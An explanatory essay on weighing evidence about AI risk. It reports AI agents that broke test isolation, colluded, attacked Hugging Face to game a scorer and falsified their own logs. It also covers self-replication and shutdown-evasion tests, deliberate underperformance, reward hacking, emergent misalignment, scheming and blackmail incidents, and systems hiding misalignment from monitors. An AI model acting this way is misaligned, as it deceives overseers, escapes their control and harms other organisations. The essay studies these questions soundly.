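The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI systems could copy themselves across the internet without human help. Its tests come from *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that cover obtaining money and computing power, copying out a system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), installing the copy on other computers and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best system of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 families. By summer 2025, two systems succeeded more than 60% of the time.

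The systems did best at the early steps, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled to install themselves elsewhere and stay there. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because its test tasks are simpler than real ones. In a real attempt, a system would also have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI tested the systems of 2025, and more capable ones have appeared since.

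A worried model in which very capable AI arrives soon implies a steep rise in such scores. A sceptical model that relies on slow progress implies a much flatter line, so the rise is evidence against it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's kind of scepticism, in which AI is a tool that people can keep under control, is compatible with the rise, because renting a server and installing software are ordinary technical work that customers want AI systems to be able to do. The likelihood ratio between this model and the worried one is therefore close to 1.

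One could tell those two apart by checking whether systems try to copy themselves when nobody has asked them to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's statement that there was "not yet evidence" of this. A tool model implies that there won't be any. Most worried models also imply none yet, because they predict such attempts from more capable systems, so the lack of evidence in 2025 is only weak evidence for the sceptic's view.

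Some people did make predictions about the abilities themselves in advance, which is unusual for this kind of evidence. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study had to forecast whether evaluators would find dangerous autonomous capabilities.

High scores are more informative than low ones. A system that completes a task has shown that it can, but one that fails might succeed with better tools or instructions. When AISI improved both for one leading system, the system's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Systems can also do badly on purpose when told to. AISI hasn't caught any of them doing this unprompted, but its detection methods became less accurate when tested on a larger system with a more complex task. Before treating a low score as reassuring, readers should check how hard the testers tried to get a high one.

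### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

Developers train many AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the designers didn't intend, for example by altering the test that a program is supposed to pass. A November 2025 post by an Anthropic researcher, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, cites evidence that systems that learn to reward hack in a company's real training environments can become seriously misaligned in other ways. He adds that researchers have begun to understand how to prevent this. In one method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the system during training that the hack is acceptable, which makes it misbehave less elsewhere.

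Both models can explain this. On a worried model, training often produces goals other than the intended ones, so bad behaviour should spread beyond the task where it began. On a sceptical model, a system that learned from human writing associates cheating with bad characters, and it stops acting like a bad character when developers break that association. The spread of the misbehaviour fits the worried model somewhat better and the easy remedy fits the sceptical one, so anyone who cites only one of these findings overstates what the work shows.

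The post's author had put some numbers on his worries before most of this evidence existed. In a talk in early 2024 he described three ways in which AI systems could become misaligned, and gave the chance that each would be catastrophic:

| Source of misalignment | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned system | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning favours misaligned personas, meaning characters that the system can play | 10–15% | No new figure |
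| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world produces agents that seek power | 20–25% | No new figure, but still his greatest worry |

He lowered the first figure because AI systems had become much larger and those trained only to predict text had still not turned into agents. The midpoint of his range fell from 7.5% to 3%, which reduced the odds by a factor of about 2.6. This is a good example of a worried researcher counting evidence against one of his own fears. The change has little effect on his total risk estimate, since he had never considered this the main danger. If the other two figures stayed the same and the three dangers were independent, his total would fall from about 37% to 34%.

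However, his forecasts can't be scored against the experiments. They give the probability of a catastrophe, and we can't infer from that how likely he thought it was that reward hacking would lead to other misbehaviour by 2025. They also come from his own later account of the talk.

A related set of experiments starts with narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small, specialised set of examples. If the examples show one kind of bad behaviour, the system may start to misbehave on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put systems through repeated cycles of bad and good training. They reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training examples.

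Earlier work had reported a reassuring finding, that a little good training quickly undoes the damage. Rao and colleagues found that this quick recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers, so both the alarming finding and the reassuring one are less robust than they looked.

Doubts of this kind reduce a likelihood ratio more than one might expect. Suppose again that an effect has a 50% chance of being real if the catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't, and that an experiment always finds the effect when it is real but also reports it 20% of the time when it isn't. The probability of a positive report is then 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20, or 60%, if the catastrophe is coming, and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28%, if it isn't. The ratio falls from 5 to about 2. A successful replication with better controls restores most of the lost strength.

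### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

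The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all of them small. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer. In his summary of the investigation, published a day later under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

How strongly this favours the worried model depends on how one describes it. The probabilities here are invented, and stand for what each model might have implied at the start of 2026 about the rest of the year:

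| Observation | Worried model | Sceptical model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get past a security barrier during a test | 95% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents jointly attack another company | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| If such an attack happens, its main aim is to cheat on the test | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |

A sceptic who calls the breach one more security failure is using the top row and will hardly change her mind. A worried researcher who talks about hundreds of cooperating agents is using the middle row. The bottom row favours the sceptic, because an attack aimed at lasting control would have been more worrying. The fullest description combines the middle and bottom rows, which gives a ratio of 5 × 0.67, or about 3.3. It leaves out the top row because an attack of this kind already involves getting past a barrier. Different probabilities would change the ratio, but both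 people should still use the most detailed description they can agree on, so that neither can choose the details that suit them.

The total number of agents also matters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in these experiments, so most of them never joined the others. That doesn't show they would have refused, since some may not have found where the messages were.

Cotra was already worried about AI before she joined the investigation of the breach, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had been wrong about. She had imagined a few agents acting separately, perhaps leaving each other occasional notes, and trying to steal the answers. She hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put so much effort into altering records. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt "more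 than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover.

Surprise alone doesn't show which way to update. If a worried person gave such an event a 1% chance and a sceptic gave it 0.2%, both will be surprised, but the event is still evidence for the worried person's model, which made it five times as likely. If both gave it 1%, it doesn't favour either model. Cotra's list records what she assumed about this incident when she began investigating it, not a forecast made before it happened. Anyone who now claims to have predicted the breach should be able to produce a dated statement specific enough to have been wrong.

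Cotra also made a new prediction that, by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. This would be hard to score, because agents may have the ability without using it, and observers would miss a well-hidden deployment. A version that people could score might be that, by the same date, an outside evaluator will report that agents kept such a deployment running undetected for a week in a controlled test.

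The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, outside that period, and that the investigators weren't asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards. The report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved in one week, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether better security would have prevented it.

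### Opposite readings of the same record

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that most current AI systems are well aligned, but that there is still reason to be very worried because developers have met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still check a system's work by reading what it did. The misaligned systems found so far could also be detected because they wrote their bad reasoning into their chain of thought, the text a system produces while it works on a problem.

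He expects more capable systems to hide misalignment better. At present, a misaligned system tends to act like a fictional villain and do something crude, such as blackmail. As systems improve, training may favour personas closer to what the system predicts a real superintelligence would be like, and a misaligned one would be much harder to catch.

His greatest worry is about training on long tasks, such as running a company for years. The argument goes as follows:

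- Companies will want such systems, and these tasks reward gaining resources and influence.
- Enough of this training produces systems that consistently pursue long-term goals of their own.
- Most such systems have a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody changes their goals.
- Training that rewards only results can't then correct the goals, because the results look good.

He wrote in November 2025 that developers had done little training of this kind, so the good behaviour of current systems was hardly evidence about it.

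Optimists who discussed the post accept most of his description of current systems, but they say that as developers have used more and more reinforcement learning, the systems have become better at doing what developers want. They add that if those systems had plans to take over, the systems would probably have been too naive to keep the plans out of their chains of thought. Optimists also think that human writing gives a system a strong idea of good conduct before reinforcement learning begins, and that each well-behaved system can help people supervise a slightly more capable one. They expect many things to go wrong, but they think developers will survive the failures and learn from them.

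The author replied that a misaligned system could be dangerous even if it couldn't take over the world. If a company uses it to design the next system, it could secretly sabotage the safety work and pass on its own goals. Optimists doubt this would go unnoticed, since aligned systems would be monitoring it and there would be other checks on it.

Good behaviour in 2025 can't settle this dispute, because both sides expected it. But they expect different results from training on long tasks. The author thinks researchers can now study this with model organisms, which are AI systems deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can examine it. For example, they could train a system on a simulated business and test whether it seeks resources and influence in situations unrelated to business. If both sides first wrote down how likely they thought this was, the result would help show who was right.

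The breach came about eight months after the post. It is evidence against some optimists' expectation that each new release would cheat less. The attempts to falsify records fit the author's prediction that systems would get better at hiding misbehaviour, although investigators could still read the agents' plans in their chains of thought. The main system involved was an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent". Whether the breach is an early case of what the author fears most depends on how OpenAI trained that system.

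### What present systems show about later ones

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can learn little about a superintelligence from current AI systems. They call these systems "noisy sources of evidence" in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a chatbot to sound friendly, so it will sound friendly whatever is going on inside it. Lessons from it may also stop applying when AI systems start to modify themselves, or when someone finds a new way to build them.

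In the book they add that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower people, and that the methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. A weak system with bad goals would have good reason to behave well, so it is about as likely to do so as a system with good goals, and the likelihood ratio for good behaviour is close to 1.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that a theory which makes testable predictions only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable". They write that a colleague who brings cookies to the office could be doing so as part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They also doubt that a sharp line separates systems too weak to resist control from systems too strong to stop. They expect many systems in between that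 can resist in some circumstances, which would give developers time to find and correct problems. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. This gives them an interest in the answer but doesn't affect the logic of their objection.

Bayes' rule supports part of it. Before looking for a piece of evidence, a person can't expect it to move her estimate in a particular direction. The worried researcher in the first example had an 18% chance of going up to 55.6% and an 82% chance of going down to 12.2%:

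0.18 × 55.6% + 0.82 × 12.2% ≈ 20%

A researcher's possible estimates after seeing a result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, must average to the estimate she started with. So if no result could have lowered her estimate, none could have raised it. A theory that nothing observable today could count against may still be true, but its supporters can't claim that today's observations have confirmed it. Their confidence has to come entirely from the theoretical argument, and other people can discount it according to how much they trust such arguments.

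Yudkowsky and Soares do claim some confirmation of their theory. Their supplement lists six kinds of incident that they say "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts", including an early version of a Claude system that schemed and attempted blackmail, and chatbots that fed users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and flattery are very human, so the list fits a theory of human-like drives better. Whichever description is right, anyone who counts these incidents in favour of the theory must also count good behaviour in similar situations against it.

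Yudkowsky and Soares say that well-meaning systems and systems with strange goals behave alike in ordinary use but differ under unusual pressure, so behaviour under pressure deserves more weight. Even then, passing a test can be weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose a well-meaning system passes a stress test 95% of the time, while a misaligned one passes 80% of the time because it often recognises that it is being tested. A failure then favours misalignment by 0.20 / 0.05, or 4 to 1, while a pass favours the well-meaning system by only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19 to 1. Twenty independent passes would favour the well-meaning system by about 31 to 1. In practice, a system that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, so the passes aren't independent and twenty of them are much weaker evidence.

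Defenders of high estimates also point out that any test compares at least two theories. Their views did lead to predictions that set them apart from people who doubted that AI would become very capable or act as an agent. If a rival expects the same capable agents but no catastrophe, there may be no evidence to distinguish the two theories until very late. This is fair, but it applies equally to the rival's theory.

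Sceptics too can make their theory immune to evidence. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, and gave reward hacking as an example. Eight months later, hundreds of agents attacked another company while trying to cheat on a test. By that standard, a sceptic should now expect larger accidents of this kind than she did before. If she attributes the breach to poor security, she could say the same about any later incident. To guard against this, she should describe a possible incident that she wouldn't explain that way and say how likely she thinks it is.

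## Working with an opponent to find what would change both minds

Someone who decides alone which incident would count against her model can easily pick one that will never happen, and an opponent has good reason to object to that choice. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study of their disagreement together and say beforehand which results would shift each person's views. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) contains the full results. *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025.

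### How the 2023 project worked

The institute recruited 11 sceptics from its 2022 tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a broader search.

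Everyone estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and a collapse in which the population stays below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, which usually had a moderator, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each, and it also set four questions that took about an hour each.

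| Estimate of the risk by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The arguments seem to have changed people's estimates very little. The ratio between the two groups' median odds fell from about 333 to about 208. Most of the change came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they would have noticed without the project. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

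Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The two sides might not have understood each other, or they might have different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the years after that, or different outlooks on much more than AI.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

A simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups wrote, for example, that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing every human is very hard.

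The sceptics' version of the concerned group's list also left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right, which was on the concerned group's own list and is the objection Soares made to Carlsmith. A reader pointed out the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The team didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, although participants could judge that best. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and four said they were dissatisfied.

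The groups also disagreed when the question covered catastrophes that leave survivors. The institute asked for the probability that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

### How much an answer can teach one person

The institute used two measures to compare possible cruxes. The first, the value of information (VOI), is how much a person can expect the answer to a question to change her estimate, in either direction. A question has a high VOI if both answers are reasonably likely and would lead her to very different estimates.

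The calculation starts from a measure of uncertainty called entropy. For a probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event that the crux question asks about. The value of information is the person's uncertainty now minus the uncertainty she expects to have once she knows whether C happened:

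VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

With logarithms to base 10, this formula reproduces the published figures. Take a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. She gives the crux event a 20% chance, and she would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% is 25%. Her uncertainty is 0.244 now. It would be 0.101 if the event happened and 0.264 if it didn't, so:

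VOI = 0.244 − (0.20 × 0.101 + 0.80 × 0.264) ≈ 0.013

The most she could learn from any question is 0.244, which she would gain if an infallible oracle told her whether the catastrophe will happen. She would learn about 5% as much from this crux. That is typical of the concerned group, whose best questions had a median of 5.3%. The median for the sceptics was 9.5%. A sceptic would get about 9.5% from a question if she started with a 1% probability of catastrophe, gave an event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.4% if it happened or 0.4% if it didn't.

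The percentages make the groups comparable but hide how little most sceptics could move. Someone at 0.1% has an uncertainty of only 0.0034, about a seventieth of that of someone at 25%. Her possible future estimates also have to average 0.1%, so she can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The value of discrimination (VOD) applies to two people. It is how much the answer to a question can be expected to narrow or widen the gap between them. The institute's measure of disagreement adds up two amounts. One is how much the first person's expected logarithmic score would improve if she adopted the second person's probability and that probability were right. The other is the same with the two people exchanged. For probabilities a and b, the sum simplifies to:

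D = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

VOD = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if it doesn't]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they can expect to disagree less, and a negative result means they can expect to disagree more.

The strongest shared crux was whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off "in the wild". Among the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, one of two versions of this question was the best shared crux for 49. In the pair with the median result, the participants had the aliases Blake and Yael:

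| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find this | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22.2%, and the formula gives a 5.35% fall in disagreement. In percentage points, the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7, which is one point less than the original gap. The report applies the 5.35% to the original gap instead, which gives a fall of 1.2 points.

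The effect is small partly for a mathematical reason. By Bayes' rule, neither person can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. So if Blake and Yael gave the crux the same probability, their expected gap in percentage points would equal their current gap, as long as Yael's estimate stayed the higher one. The gap is expected to narrow only because they disagree about the crux itself. Yael's probability for the crux is 9.3 points above the compromise, and her two possible estimates are 11.1 points apart. The whole expected effect is 9.3% of 11.1 points, or about one point.

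A powerful shared crux therefore needs two people who disagree strongly about whether an event will happen but agree that it would be very important. In the report's invented example, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused extreme economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning the answer would remove 99% of their disagreement. Flint and Riley, a real pair, gave the METR question 1% and 55%, and learning its answer would remove 23% of their disagreement.

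Few questions that resolve by 2030 are like this, because the concerned group expects most of the danger to come later. The institute also suggests that people who shared such a question would already disagree less, but that doesn't follow if they expect different answers to it, as Alice and Bob do.

The METR question is also unlikely to move both sides toward a middle estimate. If evaluators find the capabilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart in percentage points than before. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the more probable case, in which evaluators don't find them and the concerned group becomes less worried. AI systems have since improved a lot at some of the component tasks, but AISI judged in 2025 that they were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in real conditions.

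The concerned participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would be more worried because dangerous AI would be closer, while others would be less worried because the finding would show that evaluators were doing their job in time.

### Why each side's best questions differed

The table shows each group's median chance that an event happens by 2030, and the median value of information as a share of the maximum:

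| Event | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | VOI, sceptics | VOI, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |
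| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0% | 2.04% |
| Evaluators find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.01% | 1.51% |

Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone is so hard, and they doubted that AI systems would seek power. News about lethal technology or about a system that did seek power would therefore change their estimates. The concerned group was more interested in whether anyone will solve alignment. Its median estimate would fall to 2% if experts accepted a theoretical solution, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

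The best question for each group was whether people it already trusts will change their minds. Deferring to those people may be reasonable, since they would presumably have a good reason to change. But the question is not much use as a crux, because it doesn't identify the evidence that would persuade them.

Such a question can even widen a disagreement. Riley put the risk at 30%, and would move to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't move in either case. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, so the compromise probability is about 5%. At that probability, the researchers most likely won't change their minds and Riley will become more worried. The measure of disagreement rises by about 10%.

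Several topics that come up often in debates were useless as cruxes for the median person in both groups. One was whether the American economy will grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030. Participants didn't think such growth would be very surprising or clearly related to the risk. Another was whether the US government will require companies to test AI systems before deployment.

An event can be important even if the question about it has a low value of information. If AI caused two separate disasters that killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. The question scored low because sceptics thought these disasters had only about a one in 400 chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags, and it makes sense to list them separately because a person's probability for them may be wrong.

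### Different expectations about the longer future

Both groups thought it likely that AI systems would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They differed over how soon AI would then replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

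The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Some important tasks may still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots may improve more slowly than software. Society may also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or may find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people develop such AI by 2100 but don't deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

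The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a fall in population of more than half, and a drop in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

The medians for the separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole period. The close agreement in the last row depends on both the longer period and the wider set of outcomes. The groups' odds of an existential catastrophe before 2100 differ by a factor of about 208, compared with about 6.5 for the wider set of outcomes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will cause the most extreme outcome. The groups' medians for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%.

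The agreement about the next thousand years is less useful for deciding what to do now, because someone who expects the danger in 2300 has little reason to support drastic measures this decade. But it shows that many sceptics aren't confident that AI will turn out well. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

People can also disagree about what an event means without splitting into the usual camps. The institute asked whether world output will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, with no overlap between the two groups' answers. Yet ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some considered it a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others a sign that people had learned to control AI.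 Before arguing about whether extreme growth is coming, two people should therefore check that they agree on what it would mean.

### Whether the groups have different worldviews

The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. So the two groups partly disagreed about how to reason, whereas Koçak and colleagues traced disagreements about AI voiced on a podcast mostly to forecasts and causal claims.

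One reader objected that this is a general difference in worldview only if the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that they have to argue this way because of their position, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

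The first reader replied that this explains the long arguments but doesn't make them more reliable. Both points seem right. Repeating the project on another subject would test whether the difference is general, which the institute lists as an open question.

### What the results can't show

The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence of how much researchers in general disagree. With 22 people, chance also strongly affected the ranking of the cruxes, and only a few near the top stayed there when the team accounted for chance.

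The groups also put in unequal effort, with the median sceptic working more than twice as long as the median concerned participant. Sceptics read material that argued for concern and questioned experts on AI risk. The project is therefore better evidence that sceptics can study the case for concern without accepting it than that concerned researchers would remain unconvinced by an equally thorough case against it.

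Participants gave estimates for only one event at a time, so nobody was asked what they would think if AI systems both evaded shutdown and wrote better AI software without permission. Several such events together might bring people's views closer together than the 5% figure suggests, although the events are probably correlated.

Definitions also caused problems. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems develop subgoals such as self-preservation. But a question requiring four peer-reviewed examples had no value for the median person in either group, and one participant thought such examples would be easy to produce. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought one of the report's criteria was much harder for a large AI system to meet than the others, because it would require a team of human engineers. Opponents can also picture different events when they read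 the same question. If the question is about an AI system resisting shutdown, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless result that only technically counts.

Most of the questions won't resolve until 2030. Even then, they will mainly show who was right about the near future.

### What other formats have produced

Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects in other fields for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None said the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own, and five complained the opponent hadn't moved enough. Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, and most thought the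 work was better than their other research. People whose projects had collapsed didn't respond, so these results are probably too favourable.

Many of those scholars could run an experiment. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), opponents tested three hypotheses about political ideology and resistance to evidence in two studies with 6,181 people. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, so it is much more important for opponents in the AI risk debate to find questions they can settle sooner.

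In **double crux**, a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim that would change both their minds about the first. This is the least demanding way to look for such a claim, and it takes the two people an afternoon. There seems to be no controlled test of whether it works, and the 2023 results suggest that a single claim that would change both minds will be rare when people disagree strongly. But the search may still reveal which premises each person relies on.

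In 2021, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Ngo and others discussed alignment and the speed of AI progress at length in writing, and MIRI published the transcripts. They stated their models in much more detail than before but mostly didn't converge. Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree to test their models on whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. An AI system did reach that level in time, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had considered their models of AI progress equally credible should then have given Yudkowsky's a probability of at least two-thirds. This is modest evidence, and it concerns the speed of progress more than the danger.

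To build one of the Forecasting Research Institute's **conditional trees**, experts name events that would change their estimate of the risk, then say how likely each one is given the answers to earlier questions. The institute reported in 2024 that the method produced more informative questions than the popular ones on forecasting sites. A tree can show how several answers together would change the estimate, but it doesn't by itself require opponents to talk to each other.

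A **joint text** can record what opponents already agree on. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" published one together in 2025. They agreed, for example, that alignment is unsolved, that companies should be more transparent about their AI systems, and that a very capable AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Policymakers can act on shared recommendations before the dispute is settled. But a joint text is a poor measure of the remaining disagreement, since its purpose is to find common ground.

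Language models may make it easier to work with an opponent. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used AI to help scientists on opposite sides of a psychological dispute. In a dispute about AI risk, a language model could suggest cruxes or check that probabilities are consistent. But using one as a neutral judge would be questionable when the dispute is about whether people can trust AI systems.

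### Why a single talk moved its audience more

A Harvard audience in March 2026 changed its estimates more in about an hour than the 2023 participants did in eight weeks. Soares spent 13 minutes presenting the case that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

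That jump exaggerates the change. People chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose by just 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. How much people moved depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
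|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups already familiar with the subject probably moved less because they had already taken the talk's arguments into account, while newcomers hadn't heard them before. Both started with about the same estimates, so the familiar groups weren't held back by already being near the top. This would also help explain why the 2023 participants, most of whom had thought about the subject for a long time, moved so little. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, which is too few to show that experts become less worried.

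The study measured persuasion rather than accuracy. Confidence rose most among newcomers, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but their estimates might have moved the other way after a talk by a sceptic. Only 89 of about 180 attendees could be matched across the two surveys, and they had chosen to attend an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is also one of the study's two authors. The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

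### A procedure for two people

Nobody has tested this exact procedure. It combines the steps of the 2023 project with advice from the scholars Isch and colleagues questioned, and is meant to avoid the problems described above.

1. Choose an opponent who is curious about your view, and a third person whom you both trust to moderate. Agree in writing on the question, the number of hours each of you will spend and the date when you will stop.
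2. Write down your estimates and main premises separately before you discuss them.
3. Summarise each other's model until the other person accepts the summary. Ask what is missing as well as what is wrong.
4. Each suggest ten events that could happen within about two years. Include some that would count against your own model, and leave out questions about whose mind will change.
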